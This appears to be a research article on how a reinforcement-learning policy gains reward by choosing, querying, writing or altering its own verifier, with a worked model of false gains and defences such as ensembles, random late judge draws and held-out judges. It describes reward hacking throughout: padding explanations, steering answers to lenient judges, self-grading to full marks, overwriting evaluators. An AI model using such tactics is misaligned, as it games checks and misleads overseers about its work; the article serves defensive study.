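# Hidden, rotating and combined verifiers as defences against a policy that can pick its own grader

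## How a policy comes to influence which verifier scores it

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a verifier scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. The verifier may be a program, such as a suite of software tests or a comparison with a known answer. It may also be a judge, which is either another language model or a reward model that has learned to predict which outputs people prefer. An episode is one attempt at one task, from the prompt to the score.

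Verifiers make mistakes, and when one wrongly gives an output a high score, training reinforces that output just as it reinforces good work. The usual remedy is to improve the verifier, which assumes that the designers choose which verifier is used. In some training set-ups, the policy influences that choice. It may pick a checking tool, write its own tests, or phrase an answer so that it goes to one judge rather than another. Its score can then rise because a more lenient verifier is scoring it, even though the work has not improved.

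### Training from a verifier's score

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, shows the loop in its simplest form. The policy produces a group of outputs for the same question, 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The verifier gives each output a reward r. Training then computes each output's advantage, A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation, and makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the verifier gives 4 of 16 outputs a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted output has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. An accepted output gets +1.73 even if it is wrong. If all 16 outputs receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

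Correctness affects this calculation only through the verifier. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers. Because of this risk, DeepSeek used no learned reward models to score mathematics and coding. It did use them for general conversation, where no rule can check the answer, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because training against them for longer seemed to lead the policy to exploit them.

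### When a rising score stops meaning better work

True quality is what the designers want, as distinct from the verifier's score. Over-optimisation is training past the point where the two stop rising together. Reward hacking is raising the score through the verifier's errors while true quality stalls or falls.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, define reward hacking for a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of outputs the verifier accepts, and q the share of those accepted outputs that are wrong. The average reward is p, and the share of correct outputs is p(1 − q). Reward hacking occurs if, between two moments in training, p rises and p(1 − q) falls. For instance, if acceptance rises from 50% to 70% while the wrong share of accepted outputs rises from 10% to 40%, the average reward rises by 20 percentage points but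 the share of correct outputs falls from 45% to 42%.

In their model this happens exactly when, at some moment, p·(dq/dt) exceeds (1 − q)·(dp/dt). The left side is the correctness lost as the share of wrong answers among accepted outputs grows, and the right side is the correctness gained because more outputs pass. The process can reinforce itself, because wrong accepted answers contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so a larger share pushes the policy more strongly towards them, other things being equal.

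Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, called a proxy reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Over the full range of possible policies, a proxy meets this definition only if it ranks every policy just as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Practically any imperfect verifier is therefore hackable in principle, so it is more useful to ask how far training can go before it starts to do harm.

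*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, reported the first careful measurement of what happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward model. The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements, then optimised policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from where they started. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(α − β log d), which peaks at log d = α/β − 1. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. Penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point did not improve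 the gold score at a given KL divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping early.

Those were GPT-3-era models, and the "truth" was itself a learned model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted divergence. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √(log M) by only about 40%. However, their experiments picked or reweighted samples from a fixed model, so they apply to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

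Two other measurements from 2026 did train policies. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which the policy explains why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request. A program can compute the true quality of each explanation exactly, because it can determine which features of the request mattered. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against a flawed verifier that checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. After 150 steps the verifier's score was 0.940, while the true score had dropped from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with unnecessary features, which the verifier did not penalise. A typical late explanation cited eight features when only three determined the decision. When trained on the exact reward instead, the same policy reached a true score of 0.871.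 The size of the damage varied between set-ups, but its direction was the same in all ten replication runs.

For open-ended work no such exact score exists, so Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three frontier models as the reference. The training judge marked medical and scientific answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members. On the medical questions, that share grew from 39% to 65% under a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) but stayed between 15% and 21% under a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A good judge therefore helps a great deal, though accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't reliably predict how well a judge will perform during training. According to a survey,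 *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), judges that reason before scoring beat answer-only judges on validation tasks, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them.

All this evidence comes from fairly small policies. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and few used one with more than 32 billion parameters.

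### Five routes to influence

In the training runs above, the researchers chose the verifier, and the policy had no influence on the choice. A policy can gain that influence in at least five ways.

The simplest way is for the policy to choose among several checking tools. For example, a coding agent might have to run a check before it finishes, but be free to choose a syntax check, a quick smoke test or the full test suite. If any passing result gets the same reward, episodes that end with the syntax check are rewarded more often, and GRPO reinforces the habit of calling it. Even without any plan to deceive, a small initial tendency to call the easy check will grow, and how much it grows depends on how much the tools differ in leniency.

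In other cases, the policy writes the check itself. A policy that must fix a bug and also supply the tests for the fix can write a test that confirms only that the function returns something. Asked for an essay and a rubric to mark it by, it can list criteria that nearly any essay meets. The push towards leniency comes from rewarding the policy when its own tests pass. Model-written tests are not lenient by default. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of tests that a language model had written to repair weak suites were defective and wrongly rejected the reference solution.

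A policy may also judge its own output with the same weights that produced it. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) uses the term self-reference for agents that supply goals, feedback or updates for their own training loop. One of the survey's examples is an image generator that inspects its pictures through its own image-understanding pathway. Another common version treats the policy's most frequent answer to a question as correct. Here an update meant to improve the output also changes the judge, and experiments show that the reward can keep rising while the judge gets worse.

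A fourth route is to query the verifier before submitting. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) studies an agent that designs machine-learning pipelines and gives reasons for its choices, such as that a certain input feature matters. The verifier tests that claim by removing the feature, retraining, and checking whether performance drops. When the agent could run up to four of these tests before committing to its claims, it tended to keep the ones that passed, and its explanations became less faithful on held-out data. The evidence is preliminary, because the pattern of fewer claims with a higher pass rate appeared on four of six datasets, with three runs for each, and a quirk in how the verifier scores small pipelines may account for part of the decline. The agent also searched with fixed weights, so no training was involved. But a coding agent that may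 resubmit to a test suite until something passes has the same opportunity, and training would reinforce whatever passed.

Finally, the policy can steer a task towards a judge through the format or topic of its answer. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a safe kind of routing, in which each general query belongs in advance to either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset. The dataset determines which reward model scores the answer, so the answer itself cannot affect the choice. Suppose instead that a router reads the answer, sends anything with a clearly marked final number to a rule-based checker, and sends the rest to a language model. Gupta and Joshi report one comparison on a standard set of mathematics problems in which the rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and the language model accepted 33.6% of them. A policy that stopped marking its final number would move its wrong answers from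 the rule-based checker to the language model. Policies do learn such habits. In a controlled experiment that the survey also describes, a policy whose checker wrongly rejected English answers learned to answer in Chinese.

### Choosing, altering and exploiting

Discussions of reward hacking often conflate three different powers. We can write the reward as r = V_s(x, y), where x is the task, y is the policy's output, V is the set of available verifiers, and s is the choice of verifier from that set.

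A policy that chooses its verifier is influencing s. It leaves every verifier as the designers built it and affects only which one applies. Both the menu and the router work this way. A policy that writes its own tests has the same power, because it is in effect choosing from a menu of every test it can write.

Altering means influencing V itself. Gupta and Joshi list it as a separate point at which errors enter training, and *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) classes it as reward tampering, as distinct from exploiting a badly specified reward. In one study in the survey, Phi-4-mini, a small model, trained on programming problems with an evaluator it could overwrite. By the end, it hacked in 99.9% of cases and solved 1.2% of the problems. A policy that judges itself also alters its verifier, because each update changes the judge's weights.

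A policy needs only influence over y to exploit a verifier, and every policy has that because it produces y. The padded explanations are one example. In a starker one from the same survey, a policy was trained against a judge that tended to accept any text that opened like reasoning, and 94.26% of the policy's outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:". The policy had not been allowed to choose or modify its judge. Advance queries of the kind Lee and colleagues studied are also a form of exploiting, since they reveal a fixed verifier's errors within the episode instead of over many rounds of training.

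The distinction matters because a defence can remove one power completely and leave another intact. Pre-commitment fixes the verifier, or the rule that selects it, before the policy acts. This stops the policy from choosing the verifier, and from altering it if the policy cannot write to where it is stored, but the policy can still exploit it. An ensemble has several judges score the same output and merges their scores into one reward, so the policy cannot choose among them and must exploit enough of them at once. Random assignment picks a judge at random for each episode, and rotation changes the judge on a schedule. Both prevent choosing, and exploiting an error specific to one judge then raises the reward only when that judge is scoring. Hiding a verifier keeps the policy from querying or targeting it. A held-out judge, whose scores never update the policy, protects most against exploitation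 because training does not directly push the policy towards that judge's errors.

A held-out judge provides no training signal, so its use is in detecting false improvement. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring each attempt twice, once with the verifier used in training and once with a panel the policy has never encountered. A policy that has really improved should pass both. Moya and colleagues proved that, in their model, detection requires some evidence from outside the training run. The prompts, outputs and verdicts recorded during training have the same statistical distribution whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong, so no monitor that reads only those records can tell the two cases apart.

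## How much a free choice of verifier is worth: a worked example

A simple mathematical model shows how much a policy can gain by choosing its verifier, and how much by exploiting the errors of a verifier it did not choose. A verifier's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, so about two thirds of them lie within s of zero. The false gain is the average amount by which the score that counts exceeds true quality. If the policy has one answer and one verifier, the false gain is zero, because the verifier's errors cancel out over many episodes.

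### The most generous of k judges

Now let k judges score the same answer, each with an independent error, and let the policy keep the highest score. The answer's quality is the same whichever judge it picks, so in effect the policy picks the largest of k errors. On average that error is s·m, where

m = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx.

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. The integral weights each possible value x by the chance that one of the k errors lands there while the other k − 1 fall below it. It has no simple exact answer for most k, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the values up to k = 200, including 0.56 for two judges, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. With s = 10 points on a 100-point scale, a free choice among five judges is therefore worth 11.6 points.

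Each extra judge adds less than the one before. The second is worth 0.56s, while the sixth to tenth together add only 0.38s. For large k the value approaches √(2 ln k) from below, a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse picking the best of many sampled answers. This approximation is poor for small panels. For five judges, it gives 1.79 instead of 1.16.

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse, after a problem in auctions. In 1971 three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield tried to explain why companies earned so little on offshore oil leases. Each bidder's estimate of the oil in the ground might be right on average, but the highest bidder wins, and that is usually the company that overestimated most. Similarly, no judge in the model is lenient overall, but the judge that gives the highest score has usually overrated this particular answer.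 Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that the same thing happens whenever someone chooses the option with the highest estimated value, even if every estimate is unbiased.

The effect is large in language-model experiments. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models repeatedly write four new versions of their own instructions and keep the best-scoring one if it beat the current version. When versions were scored on 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen questions. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Using 16 times as many questions divides s by four, and the gap shrank by roughly the same factor.

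These loops reused the same questions every round, which the simple formula does not cover. For the 72 changes that the loops accepted in their first round, Hu and Tang could compare the results with a fuller version of the formula that allows for real differences between the rewrites. With 16 questions, it predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and they observed 9.1. With 64 questions, it predicted 3.8 and they observed 3.2. These are averages, and the formula was off by several points in some individual settings.

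### Sixteen answers and five judges

A policy can usually produce many different answers as well. Suppose it has 16 candidates, the number that DeepSeek-R1 sampled for each question, all of equal true quality. There are five judges, s is 10 points, and all 80 errors are independent. Suppose the policy has access to all 80 scores before it chooses an answer and a judge, which is the worst case for the designers.

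If the policy can choose both the answer and the judge, it gets the largest of 80 errors. The table value for 80 is 2.43, so the false gain is 24.3 points.

If the designers fix one judge and the policy knows which one, the policy can choose only among that judge's 16 errors. The value for 16 is 1.77, so the false gain is 17.7 points.

If the reward is the mean of all five scores, each answer's error is the average of five independent errors. Its standard deviation is 10/√5, or about 4.5 points, and the highest of 16 such errors is 7.9 points on average.

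Suppose instead that the designers pick one of the five judges at random after the policy has submitted its answer. The policy does best by submitting the answer with the highest average score across the five, so it again gains 7.9 points on average. Random assignment and averaging generally give the same expected gain. Individual rewards are noisier under random assignment because the chosen judge's error typically differs from the panel's average error by about 9 points.

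If the designers draw the judge at random but announce it before the policy answers, the policy can pick the answer that this judge overrates most. The false gain then returns to 17.7 points, the same as with a fixed, known judge. In *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) call this kind of advantage an option value, the gain from choosing after seeing the results rather than before. Drawing the judge after the policy answers removes most of that advantage.

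### When the judges make the same mistakes

Independent errors are a generous assumption, since judges trained on similar data tend to overrate the same answers. To allow for this, split each error into a part that all judges share for a given answer and a part private to each judge. If the correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the shared part has variance ρs² and the private part (1 − ρ)s². Averaging k judges shrinks only the private part, so the error of the mean has standard deviation

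s √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With ρ = 0.4 and five judges, the standard deviation is 7.2 points instead of 4.5, and picking the best of 16 answers gives a false gain of 12.7 points. As the number of judges grows without limit, the standard deviation falls only to 10 × √0.4, or 6.3 points, which leaves a false gain of 11.2 points.

| How the answer gets its score | False gain, independent errors | False gain, errors correlated at 0.4 |
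|---|---|---|
| Policy chooses both the answer and the judge | 24.3 | 23.7 |
| One fixed judge, known to the policy | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| Judge drawn at random, announced before the answer | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| Judge drawn at random after the answer (average) | 7.9 | 12.7 |
| Mean of five judges | 7.9 | 12.7 |
| Mean of an unlimited number of judges | 0 | 11.2 |

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic but towards the high end. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average of 0.39 for one panel, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 0.13 to 0.28 for others. If the correlation were 0.2, the mean of five judges would leave 10.6 points, and the mean of an unlimited panel would leave 7.9.

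The correlation makes no difference when there is a single known judge, because only that judge's errors count. When the policy has only one answer to submit, correlation cuts the value of choosing the judge from 11.6 points to 9.0, because a shared error is the same whichever judge the policy picks. Correlation hardly affects a policy that can choose among 16 answers as well as among judges, because such a policy can look for an answer that all the judges overrate and then send it to the judge that overrates it most.

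### What taking away the choice achieves

Fixing the judge lowers the false gain from 24.3 to 17.7 points, a reduction of about a quarter. Choosing the judge would add 11.6 points if the policy had only one answer, but it adds less here because choosing among answers is also a way of searching for a large error. With independent errors, a policy facing one fixed judge could recover the whole difference by considering 80 answers instead of 16.

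Averaging or a late random draw does more, because an answer then has to score well with the whole panel. The size of the benefit depends on how much of the judges' error is shared. With independent errors, going from one known judge to the mean of five removes 9.8 points; at a correlation of 0.4 it removes 5.0. At that correlation, doubling the panel to ten judges would remove less than one more point, and a single fixed judge whose errors had a standard deviation of 6.3 points instead of 10 would do as well as an unlimited panel. A designer may therefore gain more from one better judge than from many additional ones.

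None of the arrangements in the table removes errors that all the judges share. If every judge gives extra credit to long answers, a long answer gets that credit whether the designers fix the judge, draw it late or average the whole panel. Correcting this bias requires a judge that doesn't share it, or a comparison with a known correct answer or outcome (a ground-truth check).

### How the assumptions affect the numbers

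De la Pena and colleagues prove that differences in true quality can only reduce the selection bias, so the false gain is largest when all the answers are equally good. When some answers are better than others, the top-scoring one often scores highest partly because it is better, and its error need not be the largest. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) measures the reduction for a choice among three options. The false gain is 0.85s when the options are equally good, 0.54s when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21s when they are two apart. The original paper gave the last two as 0.22s and 0.05s because of a simulation error, so it overstated how quickly the false gain falls.

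Suppose the true quality of the 16 answers also varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. With one known judge, the top-scoring answer scores 25 points above the average answer, and half of that gain is real improvement and half is error. With the mean of five independent judges, the real improvement rises to 16.1 points and the error falls to 3.2. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4, those figures are 14.3 and 7.4. Averaging therefore helps the policy find better answers and also makes its score more accurate.

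Normally distributed errors are rarely extreme. If the errors had the same standard deviation but followed a Laplace distribution, which produces large errors more often, the false gain from one known judge would rise from 17.7 to 19.0 points, and from a free choice of answer and judge from 24.3 to 30.2. The false gain from the mean of five independent judges would barely change, because averaging brings the errors closer to a normal distribution. A hard limit on the errors would reduce the false gain. If every error between −17.3 and +17.3 points were equally likely, which also gives a standard deviation of 10, a free choice of answer and judge would bring only 16.9 points.

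The shape of the errors also affects true quality. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a system samples more and more answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. When the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, the chosen answer keeps getting better. With heavy-tailed errors, where very large mistakes are fairly common, it eventually becomes no better than average, because an extreme score is then almost no evidence of quality. If the errors are largest on bad answers, even normally distributed errors can make the chosen answer worse than a random pick. Such declines were rare in the sets of real answers that Gui and colleagues tested, and all occurred in code generation.

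The table also assumes that no judge is consistently more generous than another. If one of the five added 10 points to every answer, a policy with a free choice could gain at least 27.7 points by always using that judge. With a fixed judge, the same bonus would do no harm in GRPO, because it would also raise the group mean by 10 points and cancel out. A consistent bias is a reason to remove the policy's choice of judge even when the judges' other errors are small.

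Every number is higher because the policy knows all the scores. If it can only predict the errors, and its predictions have a correlation of r with the true errors, each false gain in the table shrinks to r times its value. A policy with r = 0.5 gets half the false gain, and one that knows nothing about the judges' errors gets none, however many answers it can choose from.

Finally, the model assumes no drift, meaning that the judges stay as accurate on the policy's later answers as on its early ones. But training moves the policy towards unfamiliar kinds of answer, where judges tend to be less reliable, and larger errors raise every false gain in the table in proportion to s. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used small reward models to score summaries and found that pairs of them agreed less on how to rank the policy's outputs as reinforcement learning went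 on. The falling agreement suggests that much of the new error is private, which makes averaging more useful, but Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that all their reward models shared and that training amplified.

### In training, the policy creates errors

The calculation so far describes a policy that searches through a fixed set of answers, but training also changes which answers the policy produces. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes selection from weight updates in this way. Picking the best of n answers can return only something the model already produces, and it moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 for n = 16. Weight updates can turn behaviour that was extremely unlikely at the start into something the policy does routinely.

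An answer that a judge overrates by 4s, or 40 points, turns up about once in 32,000 answers, so a policy that looks at 16 will almost never find one. But a training run that samples 16 answers for each of 2,000 questions produces 32,000 answers, probably including at least one of these. In its group of 16, that answer receives an advantage of about +2.7, and the update makes answers like it more likely. If the policy learns to produce them regularly, its false gain approaches 40 points, even though it could never choose its judge. Training can therefore produce a larger false gain than the 17.7 points in the table.

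This can happen only if the error follows a pattern. The model draws a fresh error for every answer, and a policy can't learn much from an error that applies to only one answer. It can learn that a judge rewards padding, a confident tone or a certain layout, because the same trick works on the next question. Learning to do the task can even help the policy learn such tricks faster. Moya and colleagues show that an update which favours correct answers over rejected ones can also favour wrong but accepted answers over correct ones, a mechanism they call leakage.

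Averaging and late random draws still slow this process when the pattern fools only one judge. A pattern that gains 40 points from one judge in five, and nothing from the others, adds 8 points to the mean. This incentive is weaker but still positive, so training will continue to reinforce the pattern if it doesn't lower the policy's scores elsewhere.

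## What policies do when they control their own verifier

The most direct test of the threat would let a policy choose which of several independent judges scores each answer, then train it on those scores. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. In the closest systems, the trainer chooses the judge. *LASeR* (2024) picks one reward model for each batch of prompts with a bandit algorithm, which tries several options and gradually shifts towards those with the best results. Here the best result is a low training loss, so giving high scores doesn't in itself make a reward model more likely to be picked. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) uses a router to pick a reward model for each pair of answers, and this produced better policies than single reward models or ensembles did.

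Existing experiments give policies control over the grade itself, when to consult the verifier, the judge's weights or the marking criteria, rather than a choice of judge. They can show whether training turns such control into false gains and which safeguards help, but not how much a policy would gain from choosing among judges. That gain depends on how much the judges disagree and how well the policy can predict their scores.

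### Setting its own grade

A policy that grades itself can, in effect, pick any score. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answer from 0 to 1. The tasks were classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence news summaries. In one condition, the self-assigned grade was the reward. In another, the model still graded itself but the reward was the true score, so any difference between the two conditions comes from control over the reward.

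When Llama's own grade for its summaries was its reward, that grade rose to about 0.95 while the true score stayed near 0.05. Training on the true score instead gave a true score of about 0.20. The self-assigned grade exceeded the true score by about 0.92 when it counted as the reward and by 0.55 when it didn't, so control over the reward added roughly 0.37. Some of the 0.55 gap is probably a difference of scale, because the true score measured overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary may use different words. On film reviews, where answers are clearly right or wrong, the gap was about 0.20 when the self-assigned grade counted as the reward and close to zero or negative when it didn't.

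Africa and Ting also prove that an ideal reward-maximiser would behave this way. Suppose that honest work earns at most r on average, with r below 1, and that a policy always earns 1 by awarding itself full marks. The policy then gains at least 1 − r per step by awarding itself full marks instead of working honestly. This gain is much smaller for a policy that already earns 0.95 honestly than for one that earns 0.20. A policy can also inflate its grades while still doing the work, as Mistral did on arithmetic, where it kept an accuracy of 0.75. The effect would be less extreme if the policy chose from a menu of real judges, because the highest available score would still depend on the answer.

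### Querying the verifier before committing

The machine-learning agent that Lee and colleagues studied could not set its score, but one version of it could test its claims in advance. For n claims about a pipeline, the agent's faithfulness score is

F = (1/n) Σ max(0, Q − Qᵢ),

where Q is the pipeline's accuracy and Qᵢ is its accuracy after the verifier reverses the choice that claim i defends, such as a feature or a type of model, and retrains. Because F is an average, the agent can raise it by leaving out claims that make no difference. Dropping one such claim from a list of ten multiplies the score by 10/9, although the pipeline stays the same.

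Lee and colleagues compared the agent with and without advance tests on six datasets, with three runs each. When it had the tests, the agent used an average of between 3.1 and 3.9 of the four it was allowed per proposal. If the tests improved its reasoning, more of its claims should pass, and it should make at least as many. If it only used the tests to discard weak claims, it should make fewer claims and a larger share should pass. They call this second pattern the selection signature, and they settled on this interpretation before presenting the results.

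In the table, each arrow runs from the agent without advance tests to the agent with them. Held-out faithfulness is the final pipeline's score on data the agent never used.

| Dataset | Claims per proposal | Share of tested claims that passed | Held-out faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 12.4 → 11.7 | 0.40 → 0.50 | 0.034 → 0.016 |
| Breast cancer recurrence | 10.5 → 10.3 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.008 → 0.009 |
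| Madelon (synthetic data) | 25.6 → 14.8 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.188 → 0.095 |
| Butterfly images | 15.5 → 14.3 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.093 → 0.090 |
| E-commerce text | 17.6 → 12.6 | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.069 → 0.024 |
| Electricity prices | 8.9 → 11.1 | 0.46 → 0.49 | 0.040 → 0.041 |

The first four datasets show the selection signature, but most of the changes are small. When Lee and colleagues ran one configuration twice, the number of claims differed by up to 11.4% and the pass rate by up to 0.06. In the four datasets, only the 42% fall in claims on Madelon and the 0.10 rise in the pass rate on credit scoring exceed those differences.

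Held-out faithfulness fell by about half or more on three datasets, and on credit scoring the confidence intervals of the two versions do not overlap. However, the verifier caps each measured drop at 0.02 for pipelines with ten or fewer features. All three final credit-scoring pipelines from the agent with advance tests used eight features, so their faithfulness could hardly exceed 0.02, however good the explanations were. The other version's pipelines were larger, so the cap did not apply. The cap also affected two of the three Madelon pipelines. It did not affect the e-commerce pipelines, but the pass rate fell there, so the selection signature is absent, and the results varied widely between runs. No dataset therefore shows both the signature and a fall in faithfulness unaffected by the cap, so the experiment identifies a plausible failure but does not establish how large it is.

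### When a verifier has not really been tested

A verifier can seem to resist gaming simply because it hardly affects what the agent is trying to maximise. Lee and colleagues' agent maximised Q + λF, where λ is the weight on faithfulness. To measure how much the verifier mattered, they defined the pressure ratio

ρ = (average of λF) / (standard deviation of Q).

If the faithfulness term adds 0.002 to the objective on average and accuracy varies between proposals with a standard deviation of 0.04, then ρ is 0.05, and differences in accuracy will almost always decide which proposal is chosen. In the agent's original configuration, ρ was between 0.007 and 0.089, partly because a rule reduced λ when accuracy was low. On credit scoring, this rule cut the average weight from 0.088 to 0.030. Removing the verifier's term would have changed the chosen pipeline in 5 of 18 runs, and in each of those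 the two pipelines had the same validation accuracy. The lack of gaming in that configuration is therefore very weak evidence that the verifier resists gaming.

Lee and colleagues then switched off the rule and raised λ as far as 20, which brought ρ to 42 on Madelon and 64 on electricity prices. At that weight, the verifier's term changed the chosen pipeline in 72% of runs, but the agent still did not shorten its lists of claims. When the researchers explained the averaging rule and told it to make fewer claims, it cut them by 18–35% on four of the six datasets. The agent could therefore use the trick, but it had little chance to find it on its own because its feedback never included the number of claims and it made at most 38 proposals per run. Reinforcement learning runs for thousands of episodes and reinforces whatever scored well, so this negative result gives little reassurance about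 training.

The pressure ratio, ρ, uses the average size of the verifier's term, but only differences between scores can affect a choice. A verifier that gave every pipeline the same high score would have a large ρ and change no decisions. The ratio also rises when accuracy barely varies, which inflated the figure for electricity prices. Lee and colleagues also report how often the verifier changes the decision, which is a more direct measure. For GRPO, which subtracts the group mean, the natural equivalent would compare how much each part of the reward varies within a group.

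### One set of weights for the work and the judging

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied a policy that judges its own answers during training. They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions with several requirements, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. DeepSeek-R1 had already written a checklist for each prompt. The policy wrote an answer, then judged whether it met each item. Its reward was the share of items it marked "yes". The researchers measured true quality with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check.

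The policy's average reward on a prompt is

Σ π_θ(y) R_θ(y),

where π_θ(y) is the probability of answer y, R_θ(y) is the score the model gives it, and θ stands for the weights. With a separate judge, θ appears only in π, so the average can rise only if the policy shifts towards answers that the judge already scores highly. Here θ also appears in R, and an update can raise the average by making the judge more permissive about the same answers. Dash and colleagues call the end point always-yes collapse, in which the judge accepts almost every item and the reward no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

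Without safeguards, the policy's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Another run suggests that a weak judge was not the whole cause. When a fixed copy of the starting model did the judging, the policy scored 73.8% after 200 steps, so it learned nothing useful but did not collapse. The runs differ in length, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with Chen and Pan (2026), who found in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* that image generators exploit a frozen judge, and both exploit and damage a judge that shares their weights.

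Dash and colleagues identify a second problem, which is that the judge and the policy begin with the same blind spots. The answers a model writes most easily may be the ones it is most likely to overrate. Testing the judge on other models' answers could miss this.

They countered both problems with three safeguards. First, the model votes several times on each checklist item, which makes the reward less noisy. Second, it trains as a judge on examples with known correct verdicts and on the policy's recent answers. A recent answer counts as meeting an item only if at least 75% of the votes were "yes", and as failing it if at most 37.5% were. Third, when an answer doesn't fully pass, a penalty pushes down the rate of "yes" votes on its items. An answer can fail one item and meet the rest, so some of those votes are correct, which may be why a heavy penalty did worse than a light one.

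After 100 steps, a policy with known examples, three votes per item and a heavy penalty scored 74.8%. Reducing the penalty raised this to 75.6%, adding recent answers to 76.3%, and using eight votes to 77.0%, which is 3.1 points above the starting model. Policies trained with separate judges gained 10.3 points with GPT-OSS-20B and 11.1 with GPT-OSS-120B, but over 500 steps, so the figures are not directly comparable. The safeguarded runs were also much shorter than the 400-step run that collapsed, so it is unclear whether the safeguards would have prevented a collapse over 400 steps.

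### Writing the marking criteria

*Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reversed the arrangement in Soft-SVeRL, where the criteria came from outside and the policy controlled the verdicts. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote a rubric for the task and then an answer, and a separate model trained for the purpose decided whether the answer met each criterion. The policy could therefore write easy criteria. To discourage very short rubrics, Yu and colleagues added a reward that was highest at ten criteria and fell to zero at five or fifteen, but this did nothing to make the criteria demanding.

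Yu and colleagues compared policies rewarded by their own rubrics, by reference rubrics from a dataset, or by both. The average score on three instruction-following benchmarks rose from 53.2 before reinforcement learning to 57.2 with the policy's own rubrics, 56.8 with reference rubrics and 57.9 with both. The policy's own rubrics led reference rubrics by only 0.4 points, which is too small a difference to mean much. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the lead was larger, at 43.2 against 39.6 on two of the benchmarks.

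The rubrics themselves also got worse, which a test of the policy's answers alone would have missed. Yu and colleagues had another model use the rubrics to choose between answers on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges. The model's accuracy was 68.1% with rubrics from the policy trained only on its own criteria, 71.7% with rubrics written before reinforcement learning, and 74.6% with rubrics from the policy trained on reference rubrics. Training on its own criteria made the policy's rubrics worse for factual accuracy, safety and keeping to the question, but better for mathematics.

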